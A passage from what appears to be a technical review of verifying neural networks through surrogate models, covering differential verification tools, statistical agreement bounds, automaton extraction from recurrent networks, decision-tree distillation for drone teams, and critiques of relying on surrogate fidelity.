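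To compute ε, Xiang and Shao build one network that contains both f and g and gives them the same input. If g has fewer layers than f, they add layers that pass its values along unchanged until the depths match. A final layer subtracts g's output from f's, so the combined network computes f(x) − g(x) exactly, and a tool that bounds the outputs of a single network can bound the difference.

In their compression example, Xiang and Shao start with a random network that has five hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output. They train a surrogate with two hidden layers of 10 neurons on the network's inputs and outputs, and compute ε = 26.1227. The surrogate's output therefore places the original's output within a band about 52 wide. That band would be narrow if the outputs spanned thousands, but useless if they spanned 40. Xiang and Shao plot the outputs inside the band but don't report ε as a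 share of the output range, so ε alone doesn't show that the compression was accurate.

The ACAS Xu surrogates are easier to judge. Their ε values range from 0.0013 to 0.1838. If the scores span the −0.5 to 0.5 that Paulsen and colleagues give for these networks, the error is between 0.1% and 18% of that range. Compressing each network to 20 hidden neurons worked very well for some and poorly for others.

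### How VeryDiff represents differences

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, returned to paired neurons with a more accurate way of representing the values each neuron can take. Their tool, VeryDiff, uses zonotopes, in which each value is a constant plus a weighted sum of unknowns between −1 and 1. Some of the unknowns stand for the inputs, and others for the error the verifier introduces when it approximates a ReLU.

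In the example with 2.1x and 2x, x is itself an unknown between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the standard approximation gives

f: 0.525 + 1.05x + 0.525p
g: 0.5 + x + 0.5q,

where p and q are separate error terms. When one subtracts these, the x terms nearly cancel but p and q don't, and the difference runs from −1.05 to 1.1. That is about half the width of the interval result, though still far too wide.

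VeryDiff avoids this by carrying a third zonotope for the difference. It starts at zero, because both networks receive the same input, and passes through each layer alongside the other two. Weighted sums follow the same rule as in ReluDiff. At a ReLU, each of the two neurons may be always active, always inactive or undecided, which gives nine combinations. VeryDiff adds a new error term to the difference in only three of them, where both neurons are undecided or one is undecided and the other is always active. In the example both are undecided, and VeryDiff's rule gives 0.05x + 0.05r, where r is the new error term. This ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, while the true range is 0 to 0.1.

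On ACAS Xu networks paired with pruned copies, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN and 37 for NNEquiv. On the digit networks, VeryDiff proved 352 cases, α,β-CROWN 175 and NNEquiv none. Most of VeryDiff's gain on the digit networks comes from the third zonotope, since VeryDiff proved less than a fifteenth as many cases without it. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on these networks, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. VeryDiff isn't guaranteed to reach an answer, even with unlimited time, because it refines its analysis only by halving the input region.

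### Why this doesn't help with top-1 equivalence

Teuber and colleagues found in their experiments that a tighter bound on the difference between two classifiers slowed down proofs that the classifiers agree, although one would expect it to help. They argue that any method based on differences would have the same problem.

When f predicts class i, the verifier knows only that class i's lead over class j in f is at least 0. If the bound on the difference allows the lead in g to be up to 0.2 smaller, that lead could be −0.2, and g might predict class j. Tightening the bound from 0.2 to 0.01 doesn't help, because the lead in f could still be 0. The proof fails unless the verifier can rule out any reduction at all. If the lead in f were known to be at least 0.3, the proof would succeed with the original bound, because the lead in g would be at least 0.1.

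Teuber and colleagues therefore weakened the property. Many classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and people read the highest probability as the network's confidence. Two networks are δ-top-1 equivalent if they pick the same class on every input in X where f's confidence is at least δ, for some δ of at least 0.5. (This δ is a confidence threshold and has nothing to do with the probability of disagreement in earlier sections.)

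A confidence of δ guarantees a lead. If class i has probability at least δ, every other class has at most 1 − δ, and under softmax the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference of their scores. So for every other class j,

fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

At 90% confidence the lead is at least 2.20, and at 99% it is at least 4.60. VeryDiff requires this lead in f and then checks that class i still wins in g. With five classes, a lead of 2.20 can occur at a confidence as low as 69%, so the check covers slightly more inputs than it has to. The extra inputs may cause a proof to fail, but any proof that succeeds is still valid.

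However, the property doesn't cover inputs on which f is unsure. Suppose the braking network is only 60% confident when it decides not to brake between 9 and 10 m. With δ = 0.9, it is still equivalent to the tree, even though it fails to brake. A proof about the tree would apply only to the network's confident decisions.

### What the bound costs

An obvious objection to all of these methods is that bounding the difference requires the verifier to analyse both the network and the surrogate, even though people verify a surrogate because the network is too hard to analyse.

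Complexity theory supports the objection. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that deciding ε-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so finding a violation is NP-complete, as it is for a property of one network. In their proof, they take any verification problem for a network and build a second network from a copy of the first plus an encoding of the property, so that the two differ by ε exactly where a solution exists. A fast method for deciding equivalence would therefore also make ordinary verification fast. Teuber, Kern and colleagues proved the same result for top-1 equivalence and showed that the version with a confidence threshold is at least as hard.

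In the braking example, the engineer wants to know whether the network brakes at every distance below 15 m. The tree does, but this doesn't help the engineer, because proving that the network agrees with the tree at those distances already requires proving that the network brakes at all of them.

One reply is that a single bound can serve many properties. Let T be the time to compute ε, and let t_f and t_g be the times to check one property on the network and on the surrogate. For n properties, the surrogate saves time if

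T + n·t_g < n·t_f.

For Xiang and Shao's 27 networks, t_f averaged 83 seconds and t_g about half a second. Using the surrogates saved 433 seconds overall, not counting the time to compute ε, which they don't report. If computing ε took more than 16 seconds per network, using surrogates for this one property took more time than it saved. If it took ten minutes per network, the method would need at least eight properties to save time overall, assuming the surrogates settled all of them. The bound must also hold on every input the properties cover. The standard ACAS Xu properties concern different regions of the input space, and a bound over all those regions is harder to compute, and probably larger, than a bound over one.

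The other reply is that near-copies differ in simple ways. To compare a network with a truncated copy, the verifier only has to work out how far small changes in the weights can spread, not what either network computes. ReluDiff's results support this. It bounded the difference for 100 regions of the medium digit network in 78 seconds, while the other two verifiers couldn't bound it for any of them. The complexity results don't contradict this, because they concern the worst case over all pairs of networks.

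But a near-copy has almost as many ReLUs as the original, so it is almost as hard to verify. The two replies rarely both help the same surrogate. A small student is easy to verify, but bounding its difference from the network is hard. That bound is easy to prove for a truncated copy, which is no easier to verify than the network itself. A heavily pruned copy falls in between, and Teuber, Kern and colleagues acknowledge that tracking differences may help less as the two models' weights diverge.

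Decision trees benefit least because they have no neurons to pair with the network's, so the verifier has to check them leaf by leaf. If a leaf returns the value c, ε-equivalence there means that f(x) stays within ε of c for every input that reaches the leaf, which is an ordinary verification problem about f. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong has 769 nodes and therefore 385 leaves, each with its own verification problem. Each problem covers a smaller region than the original and may be easier for that reason, but a verifier could also split f's input space without a tree.

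### Networks changed after validation

Bounds on near-copies are most useful when the engineer has already checked the original network. Suppose a team validates a network f, then prunes it (removes some of its connections or neurons) or quantises it (stores its weights with fewer digits) so that it runs on a small device. The team now deploys the changed model, g, but all the evidence concerns f. Developers usually justify such changes by measuring accuracy again on test data. A uniform error bound also covers inputs outside the test set, and because it limits the difference in both directions, engineers can use it to transfer proofs from f to g as well as from g to f.

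For instance, suppose the team has proved that the digit network classifies an image correctly, with a lead of more than 2, for any change of up to 3 units in each pixel. If the truncated copy is ε-equivalent on that region with ε = 1, it also classifies all of those images correctly, and the team does not have to repeat the original proof. The bounds for successive changes can be added. If pruning moves the outputs by at most 0.3 and later quantisation moves them by at most 0.1, the final network's outputs are within 0.4 of those of the network the team validated. A bound for truncated weights does not cover other changes on the device, such as the rounding error added if the chip also performs its arithmetic with fewer digits.

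For classifiers, a bound over a small region around each test image leaves most of the input space uncovered. Full top-1 equivalence over a large region usually cannot be achieved because pruning always changes some decisions, as Teuber, Kern and colleagues point out. They designed the confidence threshold for this case and tested it on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where pruning is attractive because the networks must respond very quickly. The input regions were boxes measured in standard deviations of the data instead of small neighbourhoods of single examples.

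VeryDiff proved 77 of these equivalence queries, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, and was typically more than 300 times faster on queries that both solved. α,β-CROWN gave a guarantee for only 10 of the pruned networks, and VeryDiff matched or improved the confidence threshold for each. For three of the 10, neither tool could prove equivalence below a confidence of 99.99999%, so those guarantees leave out nearly every decision that matters in practice.

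This kind of guarantee also depends on how well f's confidence reflects its accuracy. Teuber, Kern and colleagues consider it reasonable to trust f because it is the network that the team has validated. In practice, an operator can't tell from g's output alone whether the guarantee covers a particular decision, because the threshold applies to f's confidence, which a device that runs only g never computes.

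When a proof of equivalence fails, the verifier may return an input on which the two networks differ by too much. In a test on 900 regions known to contain a disagreement, NNEquiv found a disagreement in 890 of them within two minutes per region, and MILPEquiv did so in 305. Engineers can add such inputs to the training data and retrain the compressed network, but retraining changes the weights, so they then have to prove a new bound.

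## Using measured agreement as evidence of safety

When a verifier can't bound the difference between a network and its surrogate, an engineer can run both models on many inputs and count how often they disagree. This requires only the network's outputs, so it works even if the weights are secret or no verifier supports the architecture. It also scales to large networks, because the number of inputs needed depends on how low a disagreement rate the engineer wants to establish, not on the network's size.

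Many safety requirements are limits on probabilities, such as a 1% limit on the chance that drones collide during a mission. An engineer can add a small, known disagreement rate to the surrogate's collision probability, and the total may still be under the limit. Proofs about physical systems also depend on measurements. For example, the shields of Zhu and colleagues assume disturbance limits estimated by fitting a distribution to observed data.

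### How much a clean sample shows

If a surrogate and a network disagree on a share δ of inputs, the chance that n independent inputs reveal no disagreement is (1 − δ)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

δ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the surrogate and the network agree on all 20,000 test inputs, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 0.015%. In a system that makes a million decisions a day, that still allows up to about 150 disagreements a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would require agreement on all of about 3 million test inputs.

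The inputs used to measure agreement must be independent of each other, and the surrogate must not have been trained on them. Consecutive states of one run tend to be similar, so 20,000 states from 200 runs contain much less information than 20,000 states that each come from a different run.

The sampled inputs must also resemble those the system will meet in use. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the sample, the disagreement rate in use is at most k·δ. With k = 20, a δ of 0.015% allows a disagreement rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 disagreements a day at a million inputs a day.

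When the outputs are numbers, the engineer can instead sample the size of the difference between the surrogate and the network. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) learns a simple model of the network together with a margin. With a stated confidence, the two differ by more than the margin on at most a stated share of inputs, which is a statistical version of the uniform error bound. If the simple model is robust with that margin to spare, the network is robust too, except on the stated share of inputs.

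Geng and colleagues verified small surrogates of camera-based controllers. In each region of starting states, they ran the network and the surrogate from 60 random starts and recorded the largest distance between the two runs from each start. They set the limit at the 58th smallest of these 60 distances. A standard result called conformal prediction then guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that the two runs from the next random start in that region stay within the limit of each other.

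According to their theorem, with 95% probability, the widened set contains every state the network can reach from the region. This is stronger than a guarantee for a random run. If 1% of the starting states lead to runs far outside the limit, the guarantee for a random run still holds, but the widened set misses some states the network can reach.

### Extracting an automaton with queries

Sampling is a natural choice for recurrent networks because they take input sequences of any length, and no test can cover every sequence. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted automata from networks that accept or reject finite sequences of symbols. They used Angluin's L* algorithm (1987), which learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query.

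L* makes a membership query by running the network on a word to see whether the network accepts it. L* uses the results to determine which states the automaton needs. Suppose the network accepts words with an even number of a's. It accepts the empty word and rejects "a", so these two must lead to different states. The word "aa" behaves like the empty word whatever letters follow it, so L* assigns both to the same state. Once L* has determined where each letter leads from each state, it proposes an automaton, called the hypothesis.

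An equivalence query checks whether the hypothesis accepts exactly the same words as the network. If it doesn't, L* needs a word on which they differ to add states. Weiss and colleagues expected an exact answer to be intractable for a recurrent network, so a test must replace it. The simplest test compares the hypothesis and the network on random words.

Random words can be a poor test. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters. Using random words to compare its automaton with the network, L* ran for 400 seconds and produced an automaton that handled parentheses nested at most two levels deep. It agreed with the network on 87.1% of the training words. Random words rarely contain deep nesting, so they rarely exposed the difference.

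Their own test builds a second, rough automaton by grouping similar internal states of the network. When the two automata disagree on a word, the test runs the network on that word to see which is wrong, then corrects that one. With this test, the automaton reached eight levels and 99.98% agreement. They acknowledge that agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network.

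Another of their networks, which had learned to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 2,000 test words correctly. By the formula above, its error rate is below 0.15% on words drawn the same way. The search found within 1.6 seconds that the network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign, whereas random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the extraction also failed, since the last automaton it completed had 134 states and classified the training words hardly better than chance.

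### Checking the property during extraction

An inaccurate automaton can still lead to a real mistake in the network. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, therefore check the property on every hypothesis, without waiting for an accurate one. The property is itself an automaton that accepts every word the network is allowed to accept. Their procedure works as follows:

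1. L* proposes a hypothesis.
2. A verifier checks whether the hypothesis accepts any forbidden word. This check is exact and fast for automata.
3. If it finds such a word, the network is run on it. If the network accepts it too, the mistake is real and the procedure stops. Otherwise, L* uses the word to improve the hypothesis.
4. If the hypothesis accepts no forbidden word, the procedure draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If it finds one, L* improves the hypothesis. If it finds none, the procedure reports that the property is satisfied.

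The idea comes from black-box checking, a method for testing systems whose internals are unknown. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) points out an advantage of testing the verifier's counterexample first. If the system doesn't behave on the counterexample as the hypothesis predicts, a single run shows that the two aren't equivalent, without any random search.

A reported mistake is certain, because the network has made it. A report that the property is satisfied is statistical. The hypothesis accepts no forbidden word, so any forbidden word that the network accepts is one the hypothesis rejects. Therefore

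P(network accepts a forbidden word) ≤ P(network accepts and hypothesis rejects) < δ,

with confidence 1 − γ, where the user chooses δ and γ. Only one kind of disagreement matters here. The hypothesis may accept any number of allowed words that the network rejects.

After k earlier tests of this kind, the next one needs

(1/δ)·(ln(1/γ) + (k + 1)·ln 2)

random words. The second term is there because repeating a test gives a wrong hypothesis more chances to pass by luck. With the values that Khmelnitsky and colleagues chose, 0.0005 for both δ and γ, the first test takes about 16,600 words and each later one about 1,400 more than the last.

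The evaluation used 30 random automata over a five-letter alphabet, with a network trained on each, and checked 138 properties. It compared the method with random testing of the network alone and with extracting an automaton first and then checking it. Each run had a ten-minute limit.

| Method | Properties with a mistake found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average queries to the network |
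|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most mistakes, but using the automaton made the search over four times as fast and the counterexamples a tenth as long. The final automata averaged 26 states, compared with 319 for those extracted first and checked afterwards.

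Short counterexamples are easier to learn from. In seven further tests, the networks had to recognise chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. The property-directed method took 0.41 seconds on average and found a counterexample of only two people in every network, which shows the contact that the network had wrongly accepted. The automata used to find these counterexamples had two states each, so they can't have been close copies of the networks.

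The automaton can also help find many related mistakes from a single counterexample. In one case the counterexample was "abcee", and the letters "abce" formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the last "e", and the network wrongly accepted every resulting word. An automated version of this check found such patterns for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

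The same example shows how little the statistical guarantee rules out. Each letter is drawn uniformly from five, so "abcee" has a probability below 0.00032, and all the longer words in the family together add less than 0.000001. A network that accepts this entire infinite family could still meet the guarantee with δ at 0.0005.

How the words are drawn also affects results in practice. With a five-minute limit, uniformly random words led to mistakes for 94 properties, words generated from the hypothesis for 109, and words chosen by the network's own scores for 30. But when the words come from the hypothesis, δ refers to words drawn that way, which may be very unlike the network's inputs in use.

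*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* presents an algorithm that learns an automaton only for the words that the network accepts and the property forbids, so it needs no separate verification step. If the automaton accepts no words, the probability that the network violates the property has a proven upper bound. Otherwise, the algorithm returns real violations and an automaton that approximates the full set of them.

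### Decision trees for a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) relies on measured agreement in a closed loop with several controllers. The drones fly on a 20-by-20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within 8 cells. A network chooses the drone's moves based on what the drone observes and the messages it receives.

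Each network's surrogate is a decision tree trained on 100,000 pairs of states and actions from 1,000 missions. A tree that used only the 14 raw numbers a drone observes matched the network's action in 78.2% of states. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features for the trees to test. Adding positions and distances raised fidelity to 89.4%, adding messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding mission progress raised it to 97.9%. These figures are for teams of five drones and were measured on 20,000 pairs kept out of training. The trees have about 1,800 internal nodes each.

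They then translated the trees for PRISM, a program that computes probabilities for systems that move at random among a finite number of states. Every test in a tree has to become a test on whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid. The drones start in random cells, so PRISM returns the probability of a collision over all starting positions instead of a yes or no for each.

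A joint model of five drones would have far too many states, so PRISM checks two at a time. If the collision probabilities for the 10 pairs are right, their sum is an upper limit on the probability that any two drones collide. But how two drones fly depends on the drones around them, so the pair model has to include the other three in some form. Farooq and Iqbal replaced the other three with random movements whose probabilities they estimated from 1,000 further simulated missions.

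The whole check took 52 minutes for five drones. The model satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks for 10,000 missions and reported results for six of the properties. The table shows these six, the other two safety properties, and the second property that failed.

| Property | Required | Checked model | Simulated networks |
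|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% ± 0.09 |
| Leaving the grid | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% ± 0.26 |
| Keeping a minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% ± 0.29 |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | not reported |
| Staying in contact | at least 90% | 94.3% | not reported |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% ± 0.25 |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% ± 0.98 |
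| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% ± 0.68 |
| Taking different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% | not reported |

One of the 16 passes is doubtful. One property requires at least three captured targets with a probability of 70%, and another requires all targets captured within 200 steps with a probability of 50%. There are only three targets, and every property covers 200 steps, so these are the same event. Yet the first property passed and the second failed at 43.8%. These results contradict each other unless the two definitions differ in a way that Farooq and Iqbal don't describe.

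### Two gaps between the networks and the checked model

The 97.9% fidelity measures only how closely the trees match the networks. The model that PRISM checked also differs from the trees. At each leaf, it takes the tree's action with a probability equal to that leaf's measured accuracy, 0.94 on average, and otherwise takes a different action at random. It replaces the network's weighting of incoming messages with a lookup table that agrees with the network 96.2% of the time. It also replaces the surrounding drones with estimated random movements.

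Farooq and Iqbal tested several of these choices. Making the model always follow the tree changed the collision probability from 0.3% to 0.25%, and no property changed between satisfied and failed. With three drones, where PRISM could check the joint model, the sum over pairs gave 0.12% and the joint model 0.10%. These results are reassuring, but they compare one version of the model with another. Simulating the trees themselves for 10,000 missions would have directly measured the gap between the trees and the model, but Farooq and Iqbal report no such test. Their simulations of the networks also include the gap between the networks and the trees, so an error in the trees could cancel an error in the model.

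They do argue that errors in the estimated movements can't threaten the collision result, but their figures don't support this. They put the error for each pair at up to 0.08 percentage points, so the 21 pairs in a team of seven add at most 1.68 points. That alone exceeds the 1% limit they say the total stays well below, and adding the 0.41% computed for seven drones brings the total to 2.09%. Even five drones would reach 1.1%.

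However, the 0.08 figure may be misapplied. It comes from a test in which halving the simulated data changed the collision probability for the whole team by 0.08 points. Since it already applies to the whole team, there is no reason to multiply it by 21, and the total for seven drones would be about 0.5%. This still wouldn't be a worst case, because the change in an estimate after halving the data doesn't limit the estimate's error.

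### Whether the drone result transfers

Farooq and Iqbal claim that the safety properties verified on the trees transfer to the original networks. They first try to prove this with the bound on diverging runs derived earlier, which adds up the chance of a disagreement at every step. With a disagreement rate of 2.1% over 200 steps, the bound on the collision probability is above 4, which they acknowledge is useless. If the 2.1% applies to each drone, the bound should be 21, because any of the five drones may be the first to disagree.

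More test data would not help, because 20,000 pairs already determine the disagreement rate quite accurately, and the trees disagree with the networks too often. About once every ten steps, a drone in a team of five makes a choice that its tree would not make. The model gives a collision probability of 0.3%, so to guarantee a true probability below 1%, the disagreement probabilities over a whole mission must add up to at most 0.7%. That allows each drone a disagreement rate of 0.0007% per step, 3,000 times lower than the measured one.

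The claim therefore depends on the simulations. All six differences in the table between the model and the networks are larger than their 95% confidence intervals, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although Farooq and Iqbal state that the differences for the safety properties lie within the intervals. In each case the networks did better than the model, and both lead to the same verdict, including the failure to capture all targets often enough. This is good evidence that the model is slightly pessimistic for six properties when the drones start at random positions. The results don't cover the two safety properties without reported simulations.

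One proposed explanation for the close match in safety results is that only 7% of the disagreements occur when two drones are within two cells of each other. How much this explains depends on how common such states are. If they make up 7% of all states, the trees match the network no better there than elsewhere, and if they make up only 1%, the trees choose a different action from the network in about 15% of them.

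For two other kinds of drone network, whose messages are continuous, fidelity was only 84.7% and 86.3%, and the models satisfied 13 and 14 of the 18 properties. These networks completed the task almost as often as the first kind. Without simulations of these networks for the 18 properties, we cannot tell whether the additional failures come from the networks or from inaccurate trees.

### What the surrogate adds after simulation

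If the networks have to be simulated before anyone can trust the result for the trees, the trees are unnecessary for checking the collision limit. If the networks have a collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 simulated missions, we can conclude with 95% confidence that their true rate is below about 0.3%. This doesn't require a tree, estimated movements or a sum over pairs.

Farooq and Iqbal mention that PRISM can check the same trees again for other starting positions, such as drones that begin close together. But one can simulate the networks from those positions too, and the fidelity and estimated movements come only from missions with random starts. PRISM can also compute probabilities too small for simulation to measure. In a team of seven, the pair least likely to collide does so in 0.008% of missions, less than once in 10,000. But the model's collision probability for five drones is off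 by about 0.1 percentage points, more than ten times that figure, so the model is too inaccurate to estimate such small probabilities for the networks.

Surrogates are more useful for finding failures. Khmelnitsky and colleagues used their automata to find short counterexamples and the patterns behind them. They confirmed each counterexample by running the network, so the result didn't depend on the automata's fidelity. Engineers could do the same with the drone model by taking the runs in which it collides and running the networks from the same starting positions.

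Geng and colleagues provide the best evidence that a surrogate can also strengthen a positive result. They also applied conformal prediction to simulated runs of the network alone, using the same data and regions. The table compares those results with the surrogate results given earlier, again as shares of the truly safe starting regions.

| System | Simulation alone | Surrogates, widened states | Surrogates, widened actions |
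|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

With widened states, the surrogates verified more on all three systems. This is probably because the verifier computes how the surrogate's runs vary from one starting state to the next, so the samples only have to account for the smaller difference between the surrogate and the network. Accuracy was somewhat lower. For the mountain car, 2.1% of the regions declared safe were actually unsafe, compared with 0.8% for simulation alone, though both are within the 5% that the method allows.

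When actions were widened to allow for the worst sampled difference at every step, the surrogates verified less than simulation alone did on two of the three systems.

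## The case against relying on a surrogate

Some researchers would not accept a proof about the drones' decision trees, or about any other surrogate, as evidence about the original network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes this objection to surrogates meant to explain a model's decisions to people such as judges and doctors. Rudin's argument also applies to formal proofs, though she did not discuss them.

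A surrogate that always matched the network would be the same function, so nobody would need the network. Any other surrogate is wrong on some inputs, and its user often doesn't know which ones. In Rudin's view, if a surrogate agrees with the network 90% of the time, someone who can't tell which 10% is wrong can't trust the surrogate, and so can't trust the network because of it. The user also has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

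Rudin proposes training an interpretable model from the start and deploying that. COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 inputs to predict whether someone will be arrested again. According to Rudin, three rules about age and past crimes predict this equally well. She had worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not yet found a high-stakes application that required a black box.

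### Where the argument holds

The first half of the argument assumes that a faithful surrogate could replace the network. The exact trees of Chang and colleagues could, at least when they are small enough to run, but some surrogates are only useful for analysis. The merged network of Cohen and colleagues returns 70x where the original returns 34x, so it could not replace the original, yet any upper limit proved for it also holds for the original. Rudin adds that if a perfectly faithful explanation existed, the original model would itself be interpretable. But a tree with millions of leaves could match a network exactly and still be impossible for anyone to read.

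The second half of Rudin's argument does not account for proven error bounds. If the surrogate has a uniform error bound and satisfies the property with enough margin to cover that error, the proof carries over to the network no matter where the two models differ. The argument is correct, however, when the only link between the models is a fidelity score. The tree in the braking example has 99% fidelity, but that score cannot be used to locate the metre where the network fails to brake.

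Running both models on every input as it arrives can detect disagreements on individual decisions, but the system then needs a rule for handling them. If it follows the surrogate whenever the models disagree, its output is always the surrogate's, and the network is unnecessary. It could instead hand the decision to a person or a backup controller, but the safety proof would then have to cover what they do.

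Rudin's other objection is that two models can make the same predictions from different features. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

If a surrogate and the original model give the same output on every input that a property covers, either both satisfy the property or neither does. A fidelity score on ordinary records doesn't establish this. Suppose the property is that changing only a person's race never changes the prediction. Checking it on the original model requires pairs of people who differ only in race, and the fidelity score doesn't test such pairs. The linear model violates the property, while COMPAS may satisfy it. The opposite error is also possible.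 A surrogate that reads only age and criminal history must satisfy the property, but it could still agree closely with a model that uses race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

High agreement can be hard to reach even when the surrogate is large enough to achieve it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled networks into students with the same architecture, so a student could have copied its teacher perfectly by having the same weights.

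Stanton and colleagues distilled a small network for handwritten digits and, given enough images, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. They also ran a harder test with ResNet-56, a network with 56 layers, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Agreement stayed below 80%, even after they added synthetic images to the training data. When the teacher was a group of five such networks with averaged predictions, they tried many ways of varying the training images, and the best gave 86% agreement.

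Too little data only partly explained the mismatch, because students also failed to match their teachers on the images used for distillation. In a simplified experiment with a 20-layer network, student and teacher agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83.3% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training still led to a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement reached nearly 100%, which showed that a matching student existed but that the training procedure couldn't find it without starting close to it.

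Stanton and colleagues found that closer agreement with the teacher did not always make a student more accurate. But in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only a fraction of the teacher's data and found a strong correlation between agreement and the accuracy gained from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only weak correlations between fidelity and performance.

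The most encouraging recent result is for networks that classify particle jets. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares each distilled student with the same student trained without a teacher. Distillation brought the student's predicted probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 teacher-student pairs, and on average it cut the divergence between them by more than half. Distillation therefore transfers a good deal of the teacher's behaviour, but a proof that relies on agreement needs the remaining difference to be very small, and halving it may not be nearly enough.

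### Agreement between models that are both right

Two accurate models agree on most inputs even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. This higher agreement doesn't make the 75% model a better copy of the 95% model, since they were trained independently.

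The soft decision tree that Frosst and Hinton trained without the network shows how large this effect can be. Given their accuracies, the tree and the network must have agreed on at least 93.66% of the test digits.

Stanton and colleagues trained control students on a different teacher and measured how often they agreed with the original one, to separate copying from shared accuracy. In many cases, the control students agreed with the original teacher nearly as often as the students trained to imitate it. A fidelity score is therefore weak evidence of imitation without such a comparison.

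A violation of a safety property is usually a mistake by the network. If a surrogate agrees with the network mainly because both are right, the two will tend to differ where the network is wrong, and the surrogate may satisfy the property on exactly the inputs where the network violates it. A surrogate meant to reveal the network's faults therefore has to copy its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Distillation sometimes does this. In some of the jet comparisons, the student trained without a teacher was better than the teacher, and distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes. This made the student less accurate but more useful for finding where the teacher fails.

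### Surrogates that miss what the network added

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested whether a surrogate that fits a network well also captures what makes the network better than a simple model. For each data set, Eshbaugh trained a network, fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs, and fitted a separate linear model directly to the data. Eshbaugh measured fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average.

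On a data set of medical insurance costs, the surrogate fitted the network with an R² of 0.92. The network scored 0.87 at predicting the costs themselves, compared with 0.78 for the linear model trained on the data and only 0.67 for the surrogate.

The surrogate could have lost the network's advantage over the plain linear model because that advantage was only 0.09 and the surrogate left 8% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained. Most of the advantage could lie in that 8%. It is harder to explain why the surrogate did so much worse than the plain linear model. If both were the best linear fits on the same data, the surrogate's extra error of 0.11 could come only from network errors that are themselves linear in the inputs. A simple linear correction would then have cut the network's total error from 0.13 to 0.02, raising its score to 0.98. A trained network is unlikely to have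 errors that are so easy to correct. The surrogate's score of 0.67 may therefore be partly due to how Eshbaugh fitted it, or to differences between the training and test data.

A surrogate's accuracy on the task doesn't determine whether a proof about it transfers to the network. A surrogate can score 0.92 and still lack most of what distinguishes the network from a much simpler model, and a proof about that surrogate would miss any fault in the part it lacks. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows theoretically that a student's error against its teacher can fall while its error on the task does not.

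Fidelity can also change sharply from one region to another. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of homes by income. The surrogate's fit to the network was about 0.65 for homes in that range and for the top 10%, but only 0.289 for the bottom 10%. Despite the similar fit in the middle range and at the top, the surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle range and somewhat better than the network at the top.

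### The same answers for different reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, which outsiders can query but not inspect. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They did not train any of these models to imitate another, so their results concern surrogates chosen from existing models, not those made by distillation.

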